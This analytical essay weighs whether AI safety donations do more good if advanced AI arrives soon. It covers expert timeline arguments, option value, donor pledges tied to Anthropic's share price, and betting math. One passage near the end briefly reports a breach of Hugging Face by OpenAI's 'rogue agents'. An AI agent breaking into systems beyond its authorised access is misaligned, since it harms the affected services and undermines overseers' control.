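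It is much less clear whether a dollar could improve the future equally in both worlds. Some threats, such as AI-enabled coups, have had careful public analysis for only a few years, and another decade of thinking might reveal much better things to fund. But people concerned about AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, and their influence will probably shrink if governments take over AI projects or the lead moves to China. The estimate leaves open which effect is larger, and its recommendation rests on P alone.

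That is a stronger argument for choosing 2035 over 2027 than for choosing 2045 over 2035. If P were 75% in 2035 and 85% in 2045, a funder whose dollar could improve the future 14% more in the 2035 scenario would be better off aiming for 2035. Funders could easily lose enough influence over the leading projects in those ten years to make that much difference.

How much this matters to a donor depends on K. With MacAskill's K of 0.068 for 2035 and an 85% chance of avoiding a takeover, raising K by one percentage point adds about twelve times as much expected value as raising P by one point. With Taylor's K of 0.27, it adds about three times as much. Neither ratio accounts for how much it would cost to raise K or P by a point. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* thought MacAskill is more willing to wait than his critics because he believes that even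 the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value. Someone who believes this worries relatively less about extinction, and may see clearer ways to influence the outcome once the intelligence explosion has begun. Ryan Greenblatt doubts that a large share of safety work should go to better futures, and for a donor who agrees with him, the takeover figures are the right ones to use.

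## Expert arguments that give a direction but no figure

Forethought advises funders to aim for about 2035, but Ryan Greenblatt wrote in a March 2026 comment on Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* that most people should favour short timelines. Delaney lists reasons on both sides. None of the three puts a number on R, and all of them mostly consider how people should use their working time, so some of their arguments don't apply to money.

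### What the three recommend

Ord mainly argues that nobody should be confident of a narrow range of dates for transformative AI, because well-informed experts disagree so much about when it will arrive. By transformative AI he means systems that could take over the world if misaligned, and that are doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He wants governments to hedge much more against early arrival. He thinks people already working on AI safety are hedging strongly, and may even be betting on early arrival, though he isn't sure because it is hard to know everything they are working on.

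He also suspects that these people undervalue projects that take five years or more. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. He accepts that safety work is probably more neglected now than later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off should still choose it about half the time.

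Ord put the point more strongly in a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He said the chance that AI arrives first might reduce a five-year project's expected value by a fifth or even half, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. Those multiples compare two projects, so they would affect R only if an ordinary marginal dollar could buy the better one. In that case, if the alternative did the same good whether or not AI came soon, R would be 0.1 or 0.01. But Ord is mostly talking about rare openings for particular people, such as founding an institution or rising to a senior government job.

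Greenblatt agrees that the range of dates should be wide, but he still thinks most people, weighted by the quality of their work, should focus on short timelines. Levin borrowed his probabilities for full automation of AI research, which are about 25% by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. Deferring to other experts makes Greenblatt's median somewhat later but also raises his probability of very early dates, so it changes little. These probabilities affect his advice but not R.

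His other reasons do concern impact leverage. One is neglect. He also argues that work is easier to target when less has changed, that most kinds of work are more valuable in riskier worlds, and that people think better about situations close at hand. He expects work aimed at short timelines to carry over to long ones better than the reverse. The objection he takes most seriously is the better-futures argument for long timelines, which he currently rejects.

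Delaney finds the reasons for prioritising short timelines "a bit stronger" and concludes that people should perhaps focus on their 30th-percentile timeline, the date by which they think advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving. He calls this very simplistic. He says that in theory everyone should weigh all timelines, and that people should specialise, with staff at AI companies concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

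Interpolating Greenblatt's probabilities puts the 30th percentile in early 2029. Ord's put it around 2033, though he forecasts a different level of AI. Delaney's percentile also implies a rough ratio if we assume that half the leverage-weighted probability falls before that date. Then 0.3 × R = 0.7, where R is the average leverage of worlds before the date divided by that of worlds after it, so R is about 2.3. Delaney doesn't describe his percentile this way, so he may not accept the 2.3. The same calculation with Levin's multipliers puts the halfway point at about the 22nd percentile and gives a ratio of 3.6.

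### Riskier worlds

Greenblatt says his claim about riskier worlds depends on how high he thinks the risk is and on which interventions are best. That fits the success curve, on which a safety dollar can be worth more or less in a very dangerous world than in a safe one.

Delaney's advice depends on how high someone thinks the overall risk is. If they think it is low, much of it probably lies in unusually early worlds, and he suggests that the median disaster might happen at the 20th percentile of timelines. Half the risk would then fall in a fifth of the worlds, making the early worlds four times as risky as the later ones. If a dollar removes a fixed fraction of the risk, R is 4. Since a risk can't exceed 100%, this is only possible if the later worlds have a risk of 25% or less. Delaney gives the opposite advice to people who are pessimistic about all timelines, because if things go well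 at all, timelines were probably long, so it may be better to invest in those worlds.

That pessimistic argument was already circulating in 2022. In *AI x-risk reduction*, David Krueger explained why he chose a university over industry. In a follow-up that September, he said it was plausible that short timelines were hopeless and somewhat longer ones more tractable. He added that short timelines might also be less neglected, because so many people were focusing on them.

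A commenter disagreed and gave figures. If the field kept growing at its current pace, total effort might be almost 1,000 times as large in a world with twenty years to go as in a world with five. The commenter thought greater tractability in later worlds would offset only a little of this, and settled on a tenfold penalty for each decade of delay, which came from a factor of 20 for neglect divided by 2 for tractability. Another commenter would have guessed a factor of 3 to 5, but didn't think 10 was crazy.

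These are guesses about direct work, made before the release of ChatGPT. A factor of 20 per decade requires effort to grow by 35% a year, and a factor of 1,000 over fifteen years requires 58%. The five-year scenario in that exchange ends in September 2027, less than a year from now, so it differs from the fast scenarios that donors are considering today.

### Predictability

If AI research is automated by 2028, the leading companies, the main techniques and the American president will probably be the ones we have now. Ord writes that by 2035 a burst bubble may have eliminated today's leading companies, and China may have invaded Taiwan or moved ahead in chips. By then, the people now warning about AI may also have lost credibility because the changes they predicted hadn't come for so many years.

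A donor who pays today for research aimed at 2045 is exposed to all of this, while one who keeps the money until 2043 avoids it because the slow world's critical period is close by then too. Ord made this argument, which he called nearsightedness, in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Work on a distant threat can easily address the wrong problem, or one that other people would have solved anyway, so a unit of work tends to be worth more the later it comes. Saved money is less affected because its owner can spend it on whatever the last steps turn out to be.

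He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He also thought that work to enlarge or redirect the field could be worth ten times as much if done early. Surveyed experts at the time put human-level AI around 2040, so he was guessing about a gap of 25 years or more.

To see what they would mean for R, suppose a dollar spent close to the critical period does equal good in both worlds. A dollar spent today on the fast world would then do 10 times as much good as one spent today on research for the slow world, but only a tenth as much as one spent today on building up the field for the slow world. A dollar saved until close to the critical period would do the same good in both, apart from interest. So predictability raises R for money spent on research now, but has little effect on R for money that can wait.

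The same applies to Greenblatt's point about concrete thinking. He expects the benefit to be mostly psychological, so it goes to the people who plan the work. A dollar brings that benefit only if it pays them or goes through a grantmaker who is judging a concrete plan. By 2043, people in the slow world will be able to plan concretely too.

### Option value

Delaney argues that, as evidence about AI progress comes in, it is easier to switch from a short-timelines plan to a long-timelines plan than the reverse. There is time to make a new plan if advanced AI turns out to be far off, but not if it turns out to be close.

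This is a reason to fund short-timeline projects first even if R is 1. A donor with $2 million who thinks short and long timelines are equally likely, and who assumes logarithmic returns, would want to spend $1 million on each. Funding everything today buys $1 million of work for each. Funding only the short-timeline work today and investing the rest at 5% for three years buys the same amount for short timelines and $1.16 million for long ones. If AI arrives early, the donor may still find some use for the invested money, whereas money spent on research for the 2040s can't be recovered.

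None of this makes a dollar do more good if advanced AI comes soon, so it should not raise anyone's estimate of R. But it does mean two donors with the same R can rightly have different budgets this year, depending on how much of their long-timeline work can wait.

The argument applies better to money than to time, because a person can't save this year's working hours for 2040. The closest equivalent is to spend them on training, but that commits the person to a field, and those hours are then not available for direct work if advanced AI comes soon.

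Some of the work that can wait may also become unnecessary. *Which questions can't we punt*, which also concerns what to fund now, considers research that AI systems might later do themselves. If returns are logarithmic, a topic with a 50% chance of becoming redundant in this way should get half as much total work as an equally important topic with no such chance, and a topic with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much.

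### Work that must proceed in sequence

Delaney notes that community building is an exception to his argument, because nobody can compress it into the last few years. Some international agreements may be similar, since many steps have to happen one after another. Ord's 2014 essay compares this kind of sequence to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. Ord was less certain of this factor than of any other he discussed. Examples from business suggested that the necessary head start was a couple of years at most.

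Having to do work in order limits what money can achieve at least as much as it limits what hours of work can achieve. A funder can pay for more people to work at once, but step three still can't start until step two is finished. Suppose a project has four steps of two years each. If a donor funds it from the beginning of 2027, it will be done by the end of 2034. If the donor first waits three years to see whether AI arrives, it will be done by the end of 2037. That is too late if AI arrives in 2035, though the delay does no harm if AI arrives in 2045.

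Such projects are worth almost nothing in the fast world, so they lower R for a dollar spent today if they are the best use of that dollar in the slow world. They don't help a dollar held until the slow world's final year, because by then there is as little time left as in the fast world. The argument therefore also concerns the order of spending, and it weighs against holding money for its option value, because part of the money meant for slow worlds has to be spent early.

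A donor therefore has to know which long-timeline projects have steps that must be done in order. Starting a research field probably does, but hiring experienced people to work on a problem the field already understands probably doesn't, so it can wait.

### Political openness

Delaney suggests that someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to heed calls for AI safety regulation may do better to assume longer timelines. Ord expects new opportunities later, partly because mass unemployment could make slowing AI down popular with voters. He also thinks national or international projects become more likely to displace the AI companies as time passes.

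Who is in power affects the value of dollars as well as hours, and it changes R itself, because the same lobbying budget achieves different things under different governments. The effect shifts in steps, when administrations change, and the current presidential term ends in January 2029. Ord uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, to derive a 28% chance of transformative AI during this term and 35% during the next. If the next administration is more receptive, advocacy money does more good in a 2030 world than in a 2028 one, and a 2040 world may be no better than either. In that case, an analyst who counts the 2030 world as fast gets a higher R than one who counts it as slow.

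A donor who can't influence one government can quickly move money to technical research or to another country, so R falls only by the difference in value between advocacy and the next-best use. A lobbyist with ten years of contacts in Washington can't switch as easily, so this argument should matter more to people choosing careers than to donors. It also isn't certain that later governments will be more open, given Ord's worry that people concerned about AI may have lost credibility by then.

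### Transfer between worlds

Greenblatt expects work explicitly aimed at short timelines to transfer "pretty well" to long ones, and generally not to do much harm there. Work aimed at long timelines seems to him to transfer less well in practice. He doesn't estimate what share of the value transfers in either direction, though a little algebra shows why those shares matter.

Say that a project aimed at the fast world keeps a share s of its value if AI comes late, and that a project aimed at the slow world keeps a share t if AI comes early. For equally expensive projects, the one aimed at the fast world is the better choice if

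R > (odds against the fast world) × (1 − s) / (1 − t).

With no transfer, this is the opening rule, under which a 25% chance of the fast world required an R above 3. The shares below are invented.

| Share the short-timeline project keeps (s) | Share the long-timeline project keeps (t) | Required R, 25% chance of fast world | Required R, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 3 | 1 |
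| 70% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 80% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| −20% (does harm) | 0 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Transfer changes how high R has to be for Greenblatt's advice to hold, not R itself. If he is right about transfer, his advice can hold even for a donor whose R is below 1. Transfer that is equally good in both directions makes no difference. Transfer applies equally to money and time because it depends on what the work produces.

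Some people expect transfer in the other direction, with long-horizon research remaining useful if advanced AI comes soon. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post from April 2025, argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda would help, because people could give it to the first capable AI researchers as a starting point instead of relying more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. One critic replied that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but that short timelines still cut its usefulness by perhaps a factor of 10 once you count the urgent work that could have been done instead. That would put t nearer to 10% than to 80%, though the critic's factor also includes the loss of that urgent work, which t does not.

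Short-timeline work can also do harm if AI comes late. Ord's examples are giving up one's principles to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments, and making claims that will look foolish after ten quiet years. One reader objected to Greenblatt that AI companies use the same reasoning to justify racing ahead, since if AI is coming soon, responsible people had better be at the front. Greenblatt had already said that people should think about such downsides, but he usually didn't consider them a big deal. They probably vary a lot by grant. If AI comes late, little can go wrong with funding a test of current AI systems, but a campaign built around a particular year could leave the field worse off when that year passes.

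## What donors' statements and decisions imply

Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and invested in Anthropic's first funding round, has suggested publicly that his AI safety donations are worth more if advanced AI comes soon. Critics often ask him why he invests in AI if he worries about it. In comments under a forum post about Anthropic, he summed up his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He said he was open to improving it, but that any improvement would have to allow for three things: prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money without him, he gives more when he is richer, and "my philanthropy is more needed in the worlds where AI progresses faster".

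That puts R above 1 for Tallinn's dollars, but he gives no figure. "More needed" also doesn't quite mean a higher marginal value, since if advanced AI comes soon, the need for help could be great and extra money could still do little. He was also defending investments he had already made, which would have looked attractive for their returns even if R were 1.

The post's author accepted the link between Tallinn's wealth and his giving. But listed grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's money, had risen from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and in some rounds the evaluators still could not make grants they wanted to, so the author asked whether Tallinn was short of cash. Tallinn said yes, and also cited cryptocurrency prices. He added that about half of his giving doesn't appear on that list, and that the fund has no hard cutoff because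 it combines its evaluators' estimates of how the value of each extra dollar falls. The growth of roughly 60% a year in listed grants therefore probably reflects the value of his assets and how easily he could sell them more than his view of worlds where advanced AI comes soon.

Another commenter asked whether Tallinn could get money out of Anthropic in time for it to matter. He agreed that illiquidity is a big constraint and that in very short timelines his policy "does not work too well". His investments are therefore best suited to short timelines that still leave him time to sell.

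### Giving sooner and giving in fast worlds

Most of the recent argument among donors is about when to give. That is a separate question from R, as some invented numbers show.

| Good done by one dollar | Spent in 2027 | Spent in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast world (AI research automated in 2031) | 6 | 3 |
| Slow world (2045), pessimistic about late money | 2 | 1 |
| Slow world (2045), optimistic about late money | 12 | 6 |

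In every row a dollar does twice as much good in 2027 as in 2030, so a donor who believes the middle row and one who believes the bottom row should both give early, even though R is 3 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity project SecureBio Detection, argued for giving early in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). He normally gives away 50% and was considering drawing on savings to give more. Many Anthropic employees share the outlook of the effective altruism movement, and he expected the company's stock market listing to bring billions of dollars to causes he supports, making his own gifts matter less. He had seen this happen before, and wished he had given more to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours before Coefficient Giving began funding it. He concluded that funding for these causes "likely goes a lot farther in the next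 few months" than in a few years. He noted that he could be wrong if Anthropic failed, the listing took a long time, or the new donors preferred other causes.

Kaufman cited a prediction market with a median date of June 2027 for Anthropic's listing, and a suggested valuation of $300 billion. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic went public earlier, in November 2026, at about $1.5 trillion.

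One commenter in a related discussion estimated that if the new donors spread their gifts over twenty years, they might add about $500 million a year and roughly double the money going to effective altruist causes. With logarithmic returns, a dollar given before the money arrives would then do twice as much good as one given after. Another commenter thought the assumed share of their wealth that people would donate was ten times too high, which would cut the factor from 2 to about 1.1. But this commenter also thought the gifts would come faster, because many Anthropic employees expect advanced AI soon. A donor who thinks money will stop mattering once AI arrives will give quickly even if R is 1, so quick giving by those employees would be evidence about their forecasts, not about R.

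People who hold shares in an AI company face a related choice, whether to sell early and donate. One commenter pointed out that several companies are now near the frontier and one of them may pull far ahead. Suppose a donor holds Anthropic shares and believes Anthropic is the most responsible of these companies. If Anthropic wins, the shares are worth a lot but donations matter less. If Meta, xAI or a Chinese company wins, the donor may wish they had sold earlier and spent the money on regulation or international agreements. This argument compares a dollar's value across worlds that differ in which company leads, so a donor could accept it without any view on whether fast AI makes money more valuable.

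Will MacAskill's case for saving also depends on timing. In a Forethought podcast episode, he expects tenfold to hundredfold returns because the market doesn't seem to have priced in transformative AI. He also expects unusual bargains during the intelligence explosion for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. The risks he discusses include new money crowding out the saver, overspending attracting grifters, and a richer world offering worse opportunities. Donors' values could also drift while they wait, so he considers having them give their money irrevocably to an independent foundation. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

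*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes MacAskill as seeing good opportunities to give now, on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also quotes him as thinking that the best use of money will often be to spend it now on becoming able to give more, and give better, later.

Someone who thinks the market has underpriced AI can follow this advice with an R of 1 or less. One reader of the reply doubted the premise, saying that if such returns were easy to get, everyone able to take MacAskill's advice should start a trading firm instead.

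Carol N answers that future donors already hold AI shares. She uses this to argue about timing, but it is also relevant to R. In her model, a saver gains from AI shares only relative to donors who don't own them, and she doubts that many donors both expect the singularity in 2029 and keep their money in cash.

### Whether donors already equalise marginal value

Vasco Grilo, who had offered a bet against short AI timelines, argued that the good done by a marginal donation shouldn't vary much over time. If the funder now called Coefficient Giving thought its last dollar on AI safety did more good in 2025 than in 2029, he wrote, it should move money from 2029 to 2025. More generally, he argued, donors should move money from years when it does less good to years when it does more, until the differences disappear.

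Even if donors do this perfectly, we can't infer R from it. The funder doesn't know in 2025 which world it is in, so it can only make a dollar's average value over both worlds the same in every year. The table shows three ways to keep that average at 1 if the fast world has a 25% chance.

| Good done in the fast world | Good done in the slow world | Average | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
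| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.33 |

To also equalise the value of a dollar across worlds, donors would need large amounts of something like the fair-odds contracts, and AI shares are only a rough substitute for these.

Delaney replied that, from outside, the funder seemed somewhat short of grantmaking capacity, especially for technical AI work. Other people who can find good grants might therefore do more good now than later, once the funder has grown. He called this speculation. Grilo answered that the funder should also set its spending on staff so that the last dollar does equal good everywhere. He concluded that anyone who expects marginal value to fall is implying that the funder has made a mistake.

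A funder can be hiring as fast as is sensible and still have a marginal dollar that would do more good now than later. If new grantmakers take two years to train, it may leave good grants unmade this year, and moving money between years wouldn't fix this because it lacks the people to make the grants. Cook and Corlouer's estimate that funders were spending far less than the model recommended also suggests, given the model's inputs, that funders had not equalised the value of a marginal dollar across years by 2022.

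The larger obstacle now is that much of the future money isn't available yet. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so they can't move that giving into 2026. Funders with cash could spend early in their place. Coefficient Giving has sped up its spending. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Ben Smith of Semafor in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that it had already spent more than twice as much as in the previous year. But about half of the $2 billion it expects to give in 2026 is for global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and Coefficient described that increase as a one-off. The total is therefore weak evidence of whether it has brought AI safety spending forward.

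### Bets on short timelines

Grilo suspected that people turned down his bet because they don't really believe in short timelines. Whether a refusal is evidence of that depends on how much they think money would be worth if advanced AI comes soon and if it doesn't.

In a common form of bet, the person who expects AI soon receives a dollar today and repays k dollars at a later date if AI hasn't arrived by then. If it has, they repay nothing. Let p be their probability of the fast world. Count the good done by a dollar at the repayment date in the slow world as 1, and suppose that a dollar spent today also does 1 unit of good if the world is slow and R units if it is fast. Today's dollar then does 1 + p × (R − 1) on average, and repaying costs (1 − p) × k. A donor who cares only about doing good should accept if

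k < (1 + p × (R − 1)) / (1 − p).

The largest repayment worth accepting is then:

| R | p = 10% | p = 25% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 11 |

Suppose someone will repay at most 2 dollars for each dollar received. They may think fast AI has a 50% chance and R is 1, or a 25% chance and R is 3. Both views fit the bet, so it reveals R only if the bettor has separately stated a probability and if, in the slow world, a dollar does as much good today as later.

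High ratios would make such bets very attractive, though. A donor who gave fast AI even odds and thought R was 10 should be willing to repay up to 11 dollars for each dollar received. If people with short timelines turn down much milder terms, that is weak evidence against a tenfold ratio for money or against their stated probabilities, because few people want to owe a stranger a large debt and the stranger may not trust them to repay it.

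In an older forum exchange about trades between people with short and long timelines, the person proposing the trades wanted other people's working time more than money. He mainly sought partners with a similar worldview, because they would be more likely to start working on the things he considered most valuable. A commenter suggested paying people who were undecided between causes to work on safety for short timelines, but thought they would probably charge too much themselves. The proposer's preference fits the view that direct work has a higher ratio than dollars do, though it is only one person's preference.

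### Donors whose wealth rises with AI

If fast worlds bring much larger safety budgets, R at real budgets is lower than R at equal budgets. The listing shows how much money is at stake, and Canelakes describes three sources. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, and the company will match their pledges, by 3 to 1 for longer-serving staff. The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, though according to the listing documents these pledges are voluntary and revocable.

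These amounts all depend on Anthropic's share price. Sataua valued the founders' pledge at nearly $80 billion in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026), using October's private price. At the listing price a month later, it was worth $112 billion. The table scales the reported totals to other prices, including the lowest and highest in the research firm Morningstar's scenarios, as reported in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's slide tests Wall Street's lofty bets on future AI profits* (2026).

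| Anthropic share price | Fund, employee pledges and matching | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $25 (Morningstar's lowest scenario) | $41 billion | $34 billion |
| $83 (listing price) | $136 billion | $112 billion |
| $121 (record close, 3 December 2026) | $199 billion | $163 billion |
| $188 (Morningstar's highest scenario) | $309 billion | $254 billion |

The top scenarios understate the effect, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time its value rises by 50% from a baseline. At about $124.50 a share, the first addition would be worth roughly $42 billion.

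In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff estimated the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, which would fund $37 billion in giving a year if donors spent 10%. Ransohoff also calculated that annual giving could approach $100 billion if the companies' valuations doubled and donors spent 15%.

Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Asterisk expects historically large increases in AI safety funding, but Berger told Smith that his organisation has "basically no idea" what to expect from Anthropic's donors, because they are a collection of individuals. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work has influenced many of these donors, hopes they will give to fight extreme poverty.

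With logarithmic returns, R depends on how the safety budget differs between worlds, so a rough calculation is still possible. Suppose Anthropic's shares reach $188 in the fast world and $25 in the slow one, donors give the same fraction of their wealth to safety in both, and the rest of the safety budget stays fixed. The first column shows the part of safety money that depends on Anthropic shares at $92, Morningstar's central estimate.

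| Share of safety money tied to Anthropic | Fast-world budget ÷ slow-world budget | R at real budgets, if 10 at equal budgets | R at real budgets, if 3 at equal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 7.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

This probably exaggerates the gap, because Morningstar's scenarios concern revenue growth and profits, which don't necessarily track how soon AI automates its own research. Even so, a donor who starts from a threefold ratio could end up nearly indifferent after accounting for other donors' wealth.

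The effect should be weakest in the fastest worlds. Canelakes reports that the founders' shares can stay locked for up to a year after the listing, and that the Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for distributing money. Many employees will hold their gifts in donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement, though Ransohoff says such funds pay out 20–25% a year on average. If AI research were automated by the end of 2027, these donors would be rich but would have spent little, because of these delays and the usual limits on spending money quickly. R for a spendable dollar could then stay close to its value at equal budgets. If automation came in 2031, the same donors would have had four years to give.

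### The worry that AI shares crash when money is needed

The forum question *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* challenges the assumption that donors will be rich when they are needed. The asker argues that donations matter most in worlds where AGI goes badly, and that AI shares would probably collapse in those same worlds. A movement funded by AI shares would then have the most money when AGI goes well. The asker anticipates the reply that AI shares are most likely to fall because AI turns out less capable than expected, and rejects it, citing unspecified technical evidence.

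TNW raises a similar concern about outside scrutiny of AI companies. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had received about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving. TNW says that if future grants come from AI fortunes, a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for such investigations just as the need for them grew, but it doesn't explain why the need would grow then.

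The answer depends on why the shares fall. A disaster that made governments shut down AI projects would lower the share price and might make safety money more valuable. Disappointing progress would also lower the share price, but it would leave more time and reduce the danger, so donors' losses would matter less. Mission hedging relies on the second case.

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 looked more like the second case, though not entirely. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost 47.5% and the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% between 6 October and 20 November. *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (CNA, 2026) lists causes including heavy borrowing to build data centres, rising costs, inflation, proposed tariffs, and Democratic gains in the midterm elections, which investors expected to bring more regulation and a slower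 build-out. Most of these are reasons to expect slower AI, or have little to do with AI. The elections are harder to classify, because if the new Congress is more willing to regulate, advocacy money may achieve more just when the fall in shares has left donors with less to spend.

Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to how close advanced AI is. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia fell about 25% over three months, partly because its chief executive abruptly left and then returned, while forecasts of its earnings rose nearly 20%. Anthropic traded as low as $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $121.04 on 3 December (*Anthropic Aktie*, 2026). The pledges therefore gained almost two-thirds in value in eight days, and it is hard to believe that anyone's timelines changed nearly as much. Donors whose wealth swings this way do have more money on average if advanced AI comes soon, but the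 amount also varies a lot for unrelated reasons.

A few people would invest the other way. In a discussion of how a crash would affect AI safety, one commenter suggested that anyone pessimistic enough about alignment should plan for the world in which a crash allows more time, and hold assets that rise when AI shares fall. This strategy is called mission leveraging, and it makes sense for someone whose R is below 1.
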